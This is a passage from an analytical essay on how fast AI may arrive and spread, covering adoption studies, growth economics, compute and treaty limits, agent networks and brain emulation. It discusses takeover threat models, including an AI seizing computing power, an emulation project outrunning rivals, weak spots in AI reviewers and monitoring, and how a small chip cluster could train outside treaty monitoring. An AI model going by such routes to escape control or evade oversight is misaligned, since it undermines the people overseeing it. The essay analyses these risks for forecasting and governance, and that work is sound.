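People who expect AI to take decades to transform the world may think that powerful AI will spread slowly once it exists, because companies and governments take a long time to change how they work. Or they may think it will arrive late, because developers will run short of chips or money, or because researchers still have hard problems to solve. These claims need separate evidence, because spread could be slow even if a laboratory built superintelligence next year, and an AGI that arrived in 2060 could still take off within a week.

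### How a new method reaches the economy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for slow spread in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so they expect AI to change the economy profoundly, but over decades. They distinguish between inventing new methods, such as LLMs, developing products that use them, and adopting those products. Each stage has its own speed limit, and faster invention does little to speed up the other two.

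In a talk also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan illustrates the stages with programming. LLMs are the method, and an AI code editor is the product. Early adopters use the editor to make simple apps for themselves. Society fully adapts only much later, perhaps when software is tailored to each user.

The main historical parallel is the electrification of factories. A steam-powered factory ran all its machines from one engine, through shafts and belts. Owners who swapped the engine for a large electric motor gained little. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* summarises figures from the economic historian Paul David. In 1899, nearly two decades after the first central power stations opened, electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical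 power in American factories. Electrification took roughly forty years to spread through them, and productivity growth then rose by about five percentage points in the 1920s.

Narayanan and Kapoor clarified parts of their view in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025. They divide adoption into the time individuals need to learn a tool and the time institutions need to change their structures, rules and laws. They also insist that giving people access to a tool is different from getting them to use it. Almost a year after reasoning models came to ChatGPT, fewer than 1 percent of its users used one on any given day. In 2024, 12 percent of American doctors said they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 percent the year before.

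The ChatGPT example also shows how quickly such a barrier can disappear. People had been slow to learn which model to pick, but the guide reports that use of reasoning models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began to choose the model automatically.

They once dismissed the feeling that AI adoption is unusually fast as a cognitive bias, but they now see a real cause for it. Early internet users had years to get used to the idea while computers became cheaper, whereas a new AI feature reaches everyone at once, and each person has to decide right away whether to use it. They think this has probably made adoption only slightly faster.

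They also concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Even then, they expect obstacles outside the AI to limit its power. Scott Alexander, replying to them as a co-author of *AI 2027*, treated self-improvement as a central disagreement and was surprised that they had barely discussed it.

### Would a general learner need anyone to adopt it?

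Byrnes answers that these speed limits apply to tools, whereas an AGI would learn each job the way a human newcomer does and could write any software it needed.

This objection is strong against delays caused by slow product development and the time users need to learn new products, but much weaker against delays caused by institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor mention air traffic control, which still runs on mid-20th-century technology although the drawbacks of not modernising it are plain. A brilliant newcomer couldn't replace that system alone, because that takes money, legal authority and the agreement of many organisations.

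Today's LLMs fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account better than Byrnes's. None of the models that Epoch tried on its own employees' tasks met the standard it expects of staff. Companies that use LLMs still have to check their work and reorganise around their weaknesses. But Byrnes expects these limits because he doesn't think LLMs learn as people do, so they are little evidence about a brain-like AGI.

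Slow adoption protects less against harm than against disruption at work. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. They think the danger from misuse depends on whether new abilities help attackers more than defenders, and they want governments to strengthen society's defences. The same reasoning applies to the system in Byrnes's scenario. An AI that could seize computing power for itself would need no customers, and it might have a decisive advantage before most offices had adopted AI.

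*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, argues that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, it doesn't follow that they will keep resembling those of earlier technologies.

### Growth limited by the slowest task

Economists have a more precise argument for slow change. Suppose a product requires ten one-hour tasks, all done by one worker. If AI makes nine of them instantaneous, the worker can spend the whole day on the tenth, and output rises tenfold. Making the AI even faster adds nothing, because the tenth task still takes an hour. If a person had to do only one task in a hundred, output could rise at most a hundredfold.

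Economists call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use them to study the whole economy. Their model relies on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If AI performs a set of tasks with unlimited productivity, and those tasks used to account for a share s of costs, output rises by a factor of:

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

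The formula holds for σ below 1. At σ = 1 the gain becomes infinite, because the economy could then produce with almost none of the scarce tasks. The table applies the formula to three cases. Jones and Tonetti use the first two, software (about 2 percent of the economy) and half of all labour (about a third).

| Share of costs automated | Output at σ = 0.3 | Output at σ = 0.5 | Output at σ = 0.75 |
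|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.009 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| A third (half of all labour) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |

At σ = 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, an AI that did half of everyone's work for free and in unlimited quantity would raise output by less than a fifth. That is too low for a long-run forecast, because the formula leaves the displaced workers idle. If they moved into the remaining human tasks and doubled the output of those tasks, the gain would be about 48 percent. In the bottom row, the same automation could nearly triple output or multiply it a thousandfold, depending on σ, and economists have no direct way to measure σ for an economy in which AI does nine-tenths of the work.

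Jones and Tonetti also simulate a feedback loop in automation, in which new ideas lead to better machines, which help produce more ideas. They first had to estimate how quickly machines took over tasks in the past. They asked ChatGPT's research tool to list tasks that had been essential in an industry for decades and to judge how far each had been automated at different dates. By this measure, which they call "heroic", machines did about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and four-fifths in 2023. They calculate that if automation had stopped in 1950, 87 percent of the productivity growth since then would not have happened.

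They then ran two main simulations:

- **AI continues the historical pattern.** Growth in income per person rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. Average income in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would be if growth had stayed constant.
- **The whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry.** Growth passes 6 percent by 2030, approaches 10 percent by 2040 and becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need a person.

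The faster simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2 percent, about twice the actual rate, so the real economy is already behind it. The slower one depends on ChatGPT's guesses about the past. If automation proceeded at half the estimated rate, the minimum amount by which machines improve faster than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The paper is also preliminary, and its numbers may change.

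Other forecasts vary widely. Jones and Tonetti cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade, and a reply by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel that puts the figure at 0.7. They also list several models that allow for explosive growth, including a 2025 model from Epoch AI. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a response to a talk by Jones, forecasts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040 because its author expects automation sooner than Jones is willing to consider.

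*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of this divergence to weak links. But weak links slow growth only while they exist, and the economic models don't determine how long that is. In the past, engineers had to design a new machine or program for almost every task they automated, and Jones and Tonetti base both simulations on that experience. Byrnes's AGI would remove this step, at least for intellectual work. In Jones and Tonetti's own model, growth explodes once machines can do everything.

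Physical work could still delay that. Jones and Tonetti suggest that some tasks may need people for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. If people always had to do 5 percent of tasks, automating the rest would raise output about 3.6-fold at σ = 0.3, and growth would then fall to the rate at which people improve at their remaining tasks. An AI that could direct the building of capable robots would face this limit for years, but perhaps not for decades.

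Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, warns that weak links may delay the benefits of AI while bringing its risks sooner. The economy can't grow much faster until nearly every link improves, but an attacker can do great damage by breaking one, such as the financial system.

### What jobs data show so far

AI products have reached people very quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor noted that ChatGPT gained 100 million users in about two months and then took another year to reach 200 million, which they read as a sharp slowdown. The slowdown didn't last, and in September 2026 OpenAI said it had 1.2 billion weekly users. That number doesn't measure how much of their work those people give to AI.

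Payroll records come closer to measuring the effect on work. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2026), a Stanford study revised in August, uses records from the payroll company ADP on millions of American workers up to June 2026. The researchers ranked occupations by how much of their work AI could affect, then compared employment in the more and less exposed ones since ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

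Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found no widespread loss of jobs across the economy, except among workers aged 22 to 25. Employment of these workers in highly exposed occupations was 19 percent below where it would have been if it had kept pace with employment of the same age group elsewhere, up from a gap of 15 percent a year earlier. In their summary of the study, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they explain that employment fell by about 11 percent in the exposed group and grew by about 10 percent in the comparison group, so nearly half of the gap comes from that growth.

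Employers seem to have hired fewer young people instead of dismissing more of them. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks, while employment has been flat or has risen where they use it mainly to support their own work. Employment fell for young workers in jobs that depend on knowledge found in textbooks and written procedures, and rose for experienced workers in jobs that depend on practice. We would expect this if LLMs reproduce written knowledge better than knowledge gained from experience.

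Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they can't tell how much of this AI caused. The gap remains when they leave out technology companies or account for rising interest rates and remote work. But it shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in the ADP records than in national surveys. The groups had also begun to diverge somewhat before generative AI came into wide use.

Studies elsewhere are mixed. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that other researchers have found similar falls since 2022 in the hiring of young workers for jobs exposed to AI in the US and the UK. The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in the total number of employees. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially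 reduced hiring, and hiring of young people in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

These results support Narayanan and Kapoor's view of how fast AI spreads, at least up to mid-2026, but they are poor evidence of what AI can do. A model that helps to prove the Riemann hypothesis adds or removes almost no jobs, while a much weaker model can reduce the hiring of customer service staff if it is cheap and enough companies use it. In Byrnes's scenario, payroll data would look normal until superintelligence existed.

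### How long can training compute keep growing?

AI could also arrive late if LLMs need more compute than the world can supply. The compute used to train notable models has been growing about 4.1-fold a year. The table shows what larger runs would need if developers used H100 chips and each run lasted 100 days. The assumptions about speed and rent are the same as in the earlier cost estimates, and each chip is assumed to need 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling.

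| Operations | Chips | Power | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 0.4 gigawatts | $1.4 billion |
| 10²⁸ | 2.9 million | 4 | $14 billion |
| 10²⁹ | 29 million | 40 | $140 billion |
| 10³⁰ | 290 million | 400 | $1.4 trillion |

A large nuclear reactor supplies about one gigawatt, and the whole United States generates a little under 500 on average. At 4.1-fold growth, going from the top row to the bottom row takes about five years. Newer chips do more work per watt and per dollar, so the real requirements would be lower. But even with chips ten times as efficient, the largest run would need 40 reactors, and companies can't build power stations and chip factories as quickly as they can order chips.

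Money also limits compute growth, and that limit is easier to date. According to Byrnes's breakdown of the cost of repeating GPT-2, hardware became six times cheaper in seven years, or about 1.29 times a year. Spending on the largest run must therefore grow 3.2-fold a year to keep compute growing 4.1-fold. If such a run costs $1.4 billion today, it would cost 1 percent of the world's current annual output of roughly $120 trillion in about six years, and as much as that entire output in about ten. So compute growth has to slow by the mid-2030s unless chips improve much faster or AI makes the world much richer.

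Slow adoption of AI could delay the development of more advanced systems. Companies will pay for ever larger training runs only while they expect customers to cover the cost, so if adoption disappoints investors, compute growth could slow years before it reaches any physical limit.

The slowdown could stretch LLM progress over decades. Once spending grew only as fast as the world economy, about 3 percent a year, compute would grow about 1.33-fold a year. One participant in the sample efficiency debate expects LLMs to become AGI at a quadrillion parameters. At that rate, reaching that size would take 16 to 32 years instead of three to six and a half. Better algorithms would shorten that time, though perhaps by less than before, since many past gains appeared only as models grew.

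The supply of text is another constraint. The 32-year figure assumes 100 times as much training data, and people won't write 100 times as much in a few years. Developers can have models rewrite old documents or learn in practice environments, but nobody has shown that these methods can replace so much original text.

None of these limits would stop a method that needed as little compute as Byrnes expects, or even as much as Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. Shortages of chips and electricity would hold back LLMs and automated research much more than a brain-like learner, and a long stall would give researchers a reason to look for such a learner.

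### The argument from unsolved problems

Some sceptics think more compute wouldn't be enough anyway. They list basic research problems that stand between current AI and AGI:

- planning tasks that contain many smaller tasks
- continual learning, meaning that a system keeps learning while people use it
- learning how the world works from video
- learning from few examples
- coping with situations unlike the training data
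- reliability

On this view, LLMs have made no real progress on any of these problems. Since nobody can predict when basic research will succeed, AGI is very unlikely within five to ten years and might be 30 or 120 years away.

Results from 2026 have seriously weakened the claim that AI has made no progress on generalisation. A standard example of poor generalisation was MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned 57 Atari games but couldn't have played a 58th without more training. LLMs have improved rapidly on the unfamiliar puzzles of ARC-AGI-3, which is clear progress on this problem.

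Models have also become better at long tasks with many parts. In May, Google said a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three co-authors objected that the "single prompt" ran to thousands of lines. They added that nobody could check whether the agents had copied existing work, because Google had released neither the code nor the logs. But they accepted the growing evidence that agents can work on certain kinds of task for very long periods without getting stuck. The Riemann proof later in the year was a far larger project, though a mathematician guided it.

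The sceptics' other premises have held up better. Models still fall short of professionals on most real freelance projects, so reliability remains a problem. They also need far more text than a person does. The lack of continual learning is probably the most important of these limitations. Byrnes also thinks LLMs lack it, though Kokotajlo doubts that AI needs it to speed up research dramatically.

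*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) makes a different sceptical argument, that no AI has ever shown sustained self-improvement and that progress has followed smooth scaling laws with no sign of a break. The paper's main graph can't support the claim about smooth progress, because El Louadi calculated its "observed" curve from the growth of training compute and a scaling law. The curve would be smooth however the models had actually performed. A second graph shows yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, falling from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while research spending rose almost fivefold. But scores can't exceed 100 percent, so gains on any such test have to shrink as models approach that limit.

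OpenAI's record of pretraining loss now shows the kind of break that El Louadi said was missing. Researchers disagree about how much of the break AI caused, and no one has observed sustained self-improvement without human researchers, so El Louadi's first claim still holds in its strict form.

A list of unsolved problems is also hard to turn into a date. Suppose three problems remain, each with an even chance of being solved within ten years. The chance of solving all three by then is one in eight if the solutions are independent, but one in two if a single discovery, such as how the brain learns, would solve them all. Such a discovery could abruptly end decades of slow progress.

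## Could general ability come from many cooperating systems or from copied human brains?

Byrnes's takeoff and most of its alternatives end with a new artificial mind that can do nearly everything by itself. Robin Hanson has defended two futures that don't need such a mind. In the first, many tools, firms and specialists have general ability only in combination. In the second, engineers scan human brains and run copies on computers.

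Hanson's case for many systems depends on how easily competitors can copy one another. In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, he listed conditions that determine how far the winner of a technological race gets ahead. Leads grow when quality depends on a few crucial choices, or when whoever seizes a resource first can easily defend it. They shrink when quality depends on many small choices, when firms buy parts from each other, and when shared standards make a rival's work easy to copy. He argued that early humans left chimpanzees far behind because chimpanzees could not copy the changes in human brains. Farmers and factory owners could copy their neighbours, so leads among them were much smaller.

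### General intelligence as a set of services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler presents Comprehensive AI Services, a detailed model of AI without a single general agent. A service is an AI system that does a bounded job, such as translating a document or designing a machine part, and some services coordinate others. When a customer wants something that no existing service can do, a development service works out what the customer means, suggests designs, then builds and tests a new system. With good enough development services, the collection can cover any task, though no system in it can do everything.

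Drexler expects automated AI research to bring this collection to a superintelligent level. The improvement happens across many tools and laboratories, so no agent has to rewrite itself. He thinks this takeoff could be fast, and he considers his model compatible with either strong or weak central control.

The model separates learning from working, which humans do at the same time. A company can collect the experience of every self-driving car it has sold, train a better driver centrally and send the result to the whole fleet, so no car has to learn on the road. The proposal to train a future LLM on the experience of a million copies of its predecessor applies the same idea and needs the same reliable checks.

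### Would a single agent do better?

A unified agent might still outcompete the services. It could apply what it learned from one task to the next, and it wouldn't lose information in handoffs between services. It could also pursue goals that nobody has broken down into tasks. For example, an owner could tell it to make as much money as possible and leave the rest to it, which is close to Byrnes's test for AGI. Someone who wants that has a reason to build the agent even if services already meet every other need.

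Drexler replies that services could do anything useful that such an agent could, because some of them develop new services on request. The technology needed to build a self-transforming agent would also make more services easier to build, so he expects the services to come first. He also doubts that competition would force people to hand over control. In trading or combat, AI's speed may push people to let it make tactical decisions. But people usually have time to read and judge advice about strategy, and the high stakes give them a reason to keep making strategic decisions themselves.

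The reply works for jobs where customers can say what they want and check what they get. Running a company for years is harder to divide up. Thousands of small decisions have to fit together, and a manager who reviews them all slows the company down. A firm that stopped reviewing them could gain an advantage, and its rivals might have to do the same. Drexler calls the incentives to build risky self-transforming agents "remarkably small", which seems too strong.

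LLMs also developed differently from what Drexler's 2019 report could easily lead readers to expect. Companies found it worthwhile to train one broad model and adapt it to thousands of uses, rather than train a separate model for each task. Drexler partly anticipated this, arguing that a translation system would benefit from deep knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry, yet could do nothing except translate. LLMs have that broad knowledge, but companies didn't restrict them to one job. They gave the same models tools and increasingly long tasks.

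If services come first, a brain-like AGI would arrive in a very different world from the one Byrnes describes. Defenders could already have superintelligent security services, and Drexler argues that a world that had prepared them need not be vulnerable to a later agent's takeover attempt. This depends on people deploying the defences, which they might not do even if the technology exists.

### A patchwork of agents

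Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind updated the idea for LLM agents in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). They define AGI a little more strictly than usual, as AI that can do any task humans can routinely do. They suggest that a network of agents could meet this standard before any single agent does, and call the result "patchwork AGI".

Their example is a financial report. One agent searches for news and company filings, another extracts the figures, and a third runs code to find trends. A coordinating agent assigns the work and writes the summary. The example is dated because a single LLM agent with suitable tools can now attempt all four jobs. Cost is a stronger reason to divide the work. If a general model costs $1 per task, a specialised one costs 5 cents, and a router can send nine tasks in ten to the specialised model, the average cost is 14.5 cents. But the hardest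 tenth of tasks still depends on the general model, which gives its owner considerable power over the network.

Tomašev and colleagues think general ability could build up slowly as agents with new skills join the network. It could also appear suddenly if somebody introduced a much better coordinator for skills the network already had. Common standards make it easier to connect agents and tools, and if connecting a new agent costs almost nothing, the network could become much more capable before anyone has built safeguards for it. There may be no clear moment when general ability arrives, and perhaps nobody would notice at first. Tomašev and colleagues would still count the network as a weaker form of patchwork AGI if it set the goals itself and hired humans only for narrow or physical tasks.

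### Are today's agent teams the path Drexler described?

The roughly 10,000 agents behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof seem to fit these accounts, because together they did something no single AI had done. The work also had features of a service in Drexler's sense, since it had a definite end, a computer could check the result, and developers had trained the model beforehand.

However, today's agent teams generally run copies of one general model, with different instructions and perhaps different tools. Drexler expected breadth to come mainly from combining narrower systems, though his services can share components. In a team of copies, each copy already has most of the team's breadth. A large team mainly adds working time, parallel attempts and the chance to divide up a long problem.

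This affects takeoff because a team of copies can pull ahead of the rest of the world much as a single system could. When a company improves the general model behind its team, all 10,000 agents improve at once, and its competitors' agents don't. In an economy of separate specialists, by contrast, a better translator doesn't improve the engineering service.

Tomašev and colleagues say a patchwork could be made of copies, and they see an advantage in this because copies are less likely to work against each other. But copies are also likely to share blind spots. Epoch AI found that models tend to prefer their own output to better human work, so extra copies used as reviewers may not catch mistakes unless a computer can check the result.

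Today's teams therefore resemble Drexler's proposal much more in how companies organise the work than in where the ability comes from. They are better evidence that one general model can do more when many copies of it work together than that general ability can emerge from narrow parts.

### How to copy a brain

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps of whole brain emulation. Researchers first record neurons firing in living animals to learn what a correct copy should do. After an animal dies, they preserve its brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and photograph the slices with an electron microscope. Software aligns the images and traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. Modellers then turn the map into equations,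 adjust them to match the recordings, and connect the simulated brain to a real or virtual body.

Zanichelli and colleagues use "emulation" only for a model that reproduces the causes of behaviour inside the brain, at some chosen level of detail. An LLM trained on someone's diary might write convincingly like that person, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, it would probably make one up. A true emulation would find the memory or report that it wasn't there.

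By this standard, a Stanford project announced in November 2026 is a simulation. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the team plans to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain scans from roughly 100 people. The project's scanners measure magnetic fields and blood flow from outside the head and can't distinguish individual neurons.

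### From a fly to a human

The largest complete map so far covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly. Google Research announced it in September 2026 in *A connectomics milestone*. It has more than 166,000 neurons, compared with about 140,000 in a female fly's brain mapped in 2024, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*.

In March 2026, the company Eon Systems demonstrated a model of a mapped fly brain, with 139,255 neurons and roughly 50 million synapses, controlling a virtual body. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) describes the virtual fly walking, turning and grooming its antennae. Each simulated neuron adds up incoming signals, slowly loses charge and fires when it reaches a threshold. The connections never change, so the fly can't form a memory. The model falls well short of even a minimal emulation by the standards of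 Zanichelli and colleagues, whose requirements include connections that grow, weaken and disappear with experience.

Larger simulations exist, but they don't copy a particular brain. Neuroscience News' *Supercomputer Builds Most Detailed Mouse Cortex Simulation* describes a model with almost 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses that ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. Nobody has mapped a whole mouse cortex synapse by synapse, so modelers have to infer many of the connections from partial data. Futurism reports that a German team has shown its software can scale up to a network of 20 billion neurons, the size of the human cortex, on the supercomputer JUPITER. This is a test of computing capacity, and a network of the right size would also need the right connections to think like a person.

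The best maps of mammal brains cover only about a cubic millimetre. The mouse sample contains around 120,000 neurons. The human sample is less than a millionth of a brain. When Zanichelli and colleagues wrote, people had fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

Better microscopes and AI tracing have cut the cost of mapping a neuron from about $16,500 in the first worm map, published in 1986, to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. The table shows what mapping three brains would cost at $100 per neuron, and how much memory running them would take if every neuron needed 15 to 30 kilobytes, as Zanichelli and colleagues estimate for mice.

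| Brain | Neurons | Cost of mapping | Memory to run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 166,000 | $17 million | 2.5 to 5 gigabytes |
| Mouse | 70 million | $7 billion | 1 to 2 terabytes |
| Human | 86 billion | $8.6 trillion | 1,300 to 2,600 terabytes |

The human figures are probably too low, because human neurons are larger and have more connections. The images would also fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, or at least 2 billion one-terabyte drives. The best compression methods might reduce that 128-fold.

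A human brain has about 500,000 times as many neurons as the fly map. The largest map in 2020 covered about 25,000 neurons in part of a fly's brain. If maps kept growing at the average rate since then, they would reach human size in a little over 40 years. This estimate is rough because a few large grants or better AI tracing could change the rate considerably.

A complete map wouldn't be enough either, because electron microscopes show where synapses are but little about their chemistry, which affects how strongly they act. Researchers would like to learn how structure relates to function by measuring both in small animals. But nobody has yet recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once in enough detail to tell them apart. The closest attempts cover about 80 percent of a young zebrafish's brain and half of a worm's nervous system.

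### Hanson's shared boom

Hanson assumed that all this would eventually work and asked what would happen next. He thought investors would ignore an emulation project with a 1 percent chance of success while it cost a trillion dollars, but that dozens of groups would try once the price fell below a billion. Mapping a human brain for a billion dollars would mean spending only about one cent per neuron.

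Most of these projects would fail within a decade. When one succeeded, investment would rise sharply, and Hanson expected the leading project to be no more than about a year ahead of its rivals. Engineers would then look for cheaper ways to run the copy while checking that it stayed sane. Someone would start selling copies once running one cost less than paying a worker in some profession, and customers would take months or years to get approval and reorganise their work.

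Computer factories could then produce workers as fast as they produced machines. Hanson expected world economic growth to speed up enormously and then settle at the new rate, as it did after farming and industry arrived. Wages for any work an emulation could do would fall towards the cost of running one. Many firms and countries would own emulations and share in the gains, but very unequally. A leading nation might dominate as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution, but Hanson regarded that as far short of taking over the world.

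### Shulman's sudden takeoff

Carl Shulman, who wrote guest posts for the 2008 debate, thought the same technology could let one project take over. A project that can run a copy of its best engineer for less than an engineer's salary no longer has to hire. It can copy that engineer as often as its hardware allows and put all the copies to work on making emulations cheaper. Shulman expressed this as:

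ds/dt = h × e

Here s is the total research done so far, in researcher-years, h is the amount of hardware, and e is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Because research raises e, this is the same feedback loop as in the standard growth model of automated AI research, with emulations as the researchers.

If e rises in proportion to s, research doubles at regular intervals, and ten times as much hardware makes it double every five weeks instead of every year. If improvements get harder to find, so that e rises more slowly than s, the percentage growth rate falls over time on any fixed amount of hardware. In this simple version, a tenfold increase in hardware speeds up growth without turning steady growth into an immediate explosion, as Shulman wrote it could. Still, doubling every five weeks is fast enough to support much of his argument.

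He expected governments to see the stakes and seize any private project they discovered. A state could scan a few loyal experts, test copies of them to destruction, and regularly reset the other copies to a saved version to keep their aims from drifting. Millions of such copies could cooperate more closely than any human organisation. Hanson found such close cooperation implausible because twins fight and ideological movements split. Resetting copies makes them more predictable than twins, but it also erases what they have learned since the last save.

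They also disagreed about whether the leader would have a cost advantage. Yudkowsky sided with Shulman, arguing that the leader would get its researchers at cost while everyone else paid the market price. Hanson answered that a firm using its own emulations gives up the rent others would have paid for them, so they aren't really cheap. The economist James Miller added that a rival with good prospects could borrow whatever it needed. Hanson's and Miller's arguments are sound once emulations are on sale, but they don't apply while the leader keeps the only working design secret, because a rival then can't buy emulations however much it borrows.

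A year of secrecy might be enough, because each copy running at a thousand times human speed would do a thousand years of work in that time. So even if Hanson's estimate of the leader's head start is right, that head start could still lead to Shulman's outcome, provided the leader could run many fast copies from the beginning.

General ability couldn't come from copied human brains on today's chips. A current data-centre chip holds at most 288 gigabytes, so a human emulation would need 4,500 to 9,000 of them. Even at the older H100's rental price of $2 an hour per chip, one copy would cost $9,000 to $18,000 an hour. Engineers would have to make it 90 to 180 times cheaper to compete with a professional who costs $100 an hour. A company with a million chips could run at most about 220 copies, too few for Shulman's scenario.

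But mapping and modelling brains will probably take longer than making hardware cheaper. If researchers finish those steps decades from now, there may be enough computing power to run millions of copies as soon as one works. This would make Shulman's takeoff much more likely than it seems at current hardware prices, though a mapping project that costs billions of dollars would be hard to hide.

### Would scanning lead to brain-like AGI first?

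Work on emulation could also teach researchers enough about the brain to build AGI without copying anyone. Yudkowsky raised a version of this possibility when he questioned Hanson's plan to make emulations far cheaper by trial and error. He thought somebody might copy a whole bird without understanding it, but could hardly make the copy a thousand times more efficient without that understanding. He argued that anyone who understood the brain well enough to make an emulation that efficient could also improve on the brain. Hanson replied that the first emulation would contain far more biological detail than it needed, so engineers could make it much cheaper just by leaving things out. He also said his scenario deliberately assumed no other kind of machine intelligence.

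The fly's inability to remember is a better reason to expect brain-like AGI before human brain emulation. A useful emulation of a person has to learn, so its makers must know how experience changes the connections between neurons. Byrnes thinks most of human intelligence comes from a learning rule of this kind in the cortex. A team that found the rule could try using it to train a network from scratch, without mapping 86 billion neurons. The strategy that Zanichelli and colleagues recommend makes this discovery more likely, because it starts by finding out which biological details matter in small animals.

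Still, a brain map may reveal little about the learning rule, because it shows the brain at one moment, after learning has taken place. Flies have no cortex, so even a perfect fly emulation might reveal little about how the human cortex learns. The cubic-millimetre maps of mouse and human cortex haven't settled the dispute among rival theories. A team might also reproduce the chemistry of learning in great detail without understanding it, which would leave them with an expensive emulation but no simple method.

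Brain scanning seems more likely to contribute to brain-like AGI than to produce a human emulation first. Partial knowledge of the brain can be enough for a new learning method, whereas an emulation needs nearly all the neurons, their chemistry and the rules by which they change. Progress towards either could be slow, since Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. LLMs that can do much of the research would help with both, and AI already does most of the tracing that once made brain maps expensive.

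## Can people prevent or slow a sudden takeoff?

Governments could stop developers from training large models, limit how much research AI does on itself, or restrict what scientists publish. A company with a big enough lead could also choose to wait. Each measure limits something that only some kinds of takeoff need, so a rule that would halt LLMs might hardly affect a brain-like method.

### Limits on training runs and chips

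Computing power is easier to regulate than ideas because a large training run needs thousands of expensive chips, which come from very few factories and use a lot of electricity. A law can therefore set a threshold for the number of operations in a training run. Developers can calculate a run's total from the number of chips, their speed and how long they run, then report it and ask for permission if it exceeds the threshold.

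The most detailed treaty proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) calls for a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a twentieth of the number used to train GPT-4. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither.

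To enforce this, the coalition would have to know where the chips are. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers, and inspectors would track new ones from the factory. Nobody would be allowed to keep the equivalent of more than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Inspectors at these facilities would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. They would need physical access at first, though tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips might later do some of the checking.

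Scher and colleagues think the treaty would be enough to prevent superintelligence if it started today. They admit that the political will doesn't exist and that new ways of developing AI could make the treaty less effective. They also think partial versions would gain little time. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

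Better algorithms would weaken any fixed limit on training compute. If the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, as Anson Ho guesses, then within two years a legal training run of 10²⁴ operations could achieve what takes 10²⁶ today. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which could lower the limit to compensate. Scher and colleagues would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence. A limit on compute might itself slow algorithmic progress, because many past improvements helped only in large models.

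The AI Futures Project, which also published *AI 2027*, proposes a less restrictive plan in *AI 2040*. Its Plan A is a US–China deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 while AI keeps improving under supervision. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander explains that auditors from each country would inspect the other's data centres and chip factories until the United States could be confident that it could audit at least 98.5 percent of China's chips.

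Critics have questioned whether the two countries could agree on such a deal and make it work. Some people quoted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* think China wouldn't sign a deal that kept it behind, and one adds that the United States would insist on staying ahead. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains in detail how governments would monitor computing but gives them no procedures for making decisions.

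### Would chip limits catch a brain-like method?

Byrnes's estimate for training a brain-like AGI, 2 × 10²² operations, falls within the treaty's monitored range, so the run would legally need approval. But a team could carry it out on 16 H100s, which the treaty lets anyone keep without monitoring. The table shows how long such a cluster would take, assuming it runs at 40 percent of peak speed.

| Operations needed | Where the figure comes from | Status under the treaty | Time on 16 H100s |
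|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²² | Byrnes's estimate | Needs approval | 36 days |
| 10²⁴ | Carlsmith's central estimate for a brain over 30 years | At the limit | 5 years |
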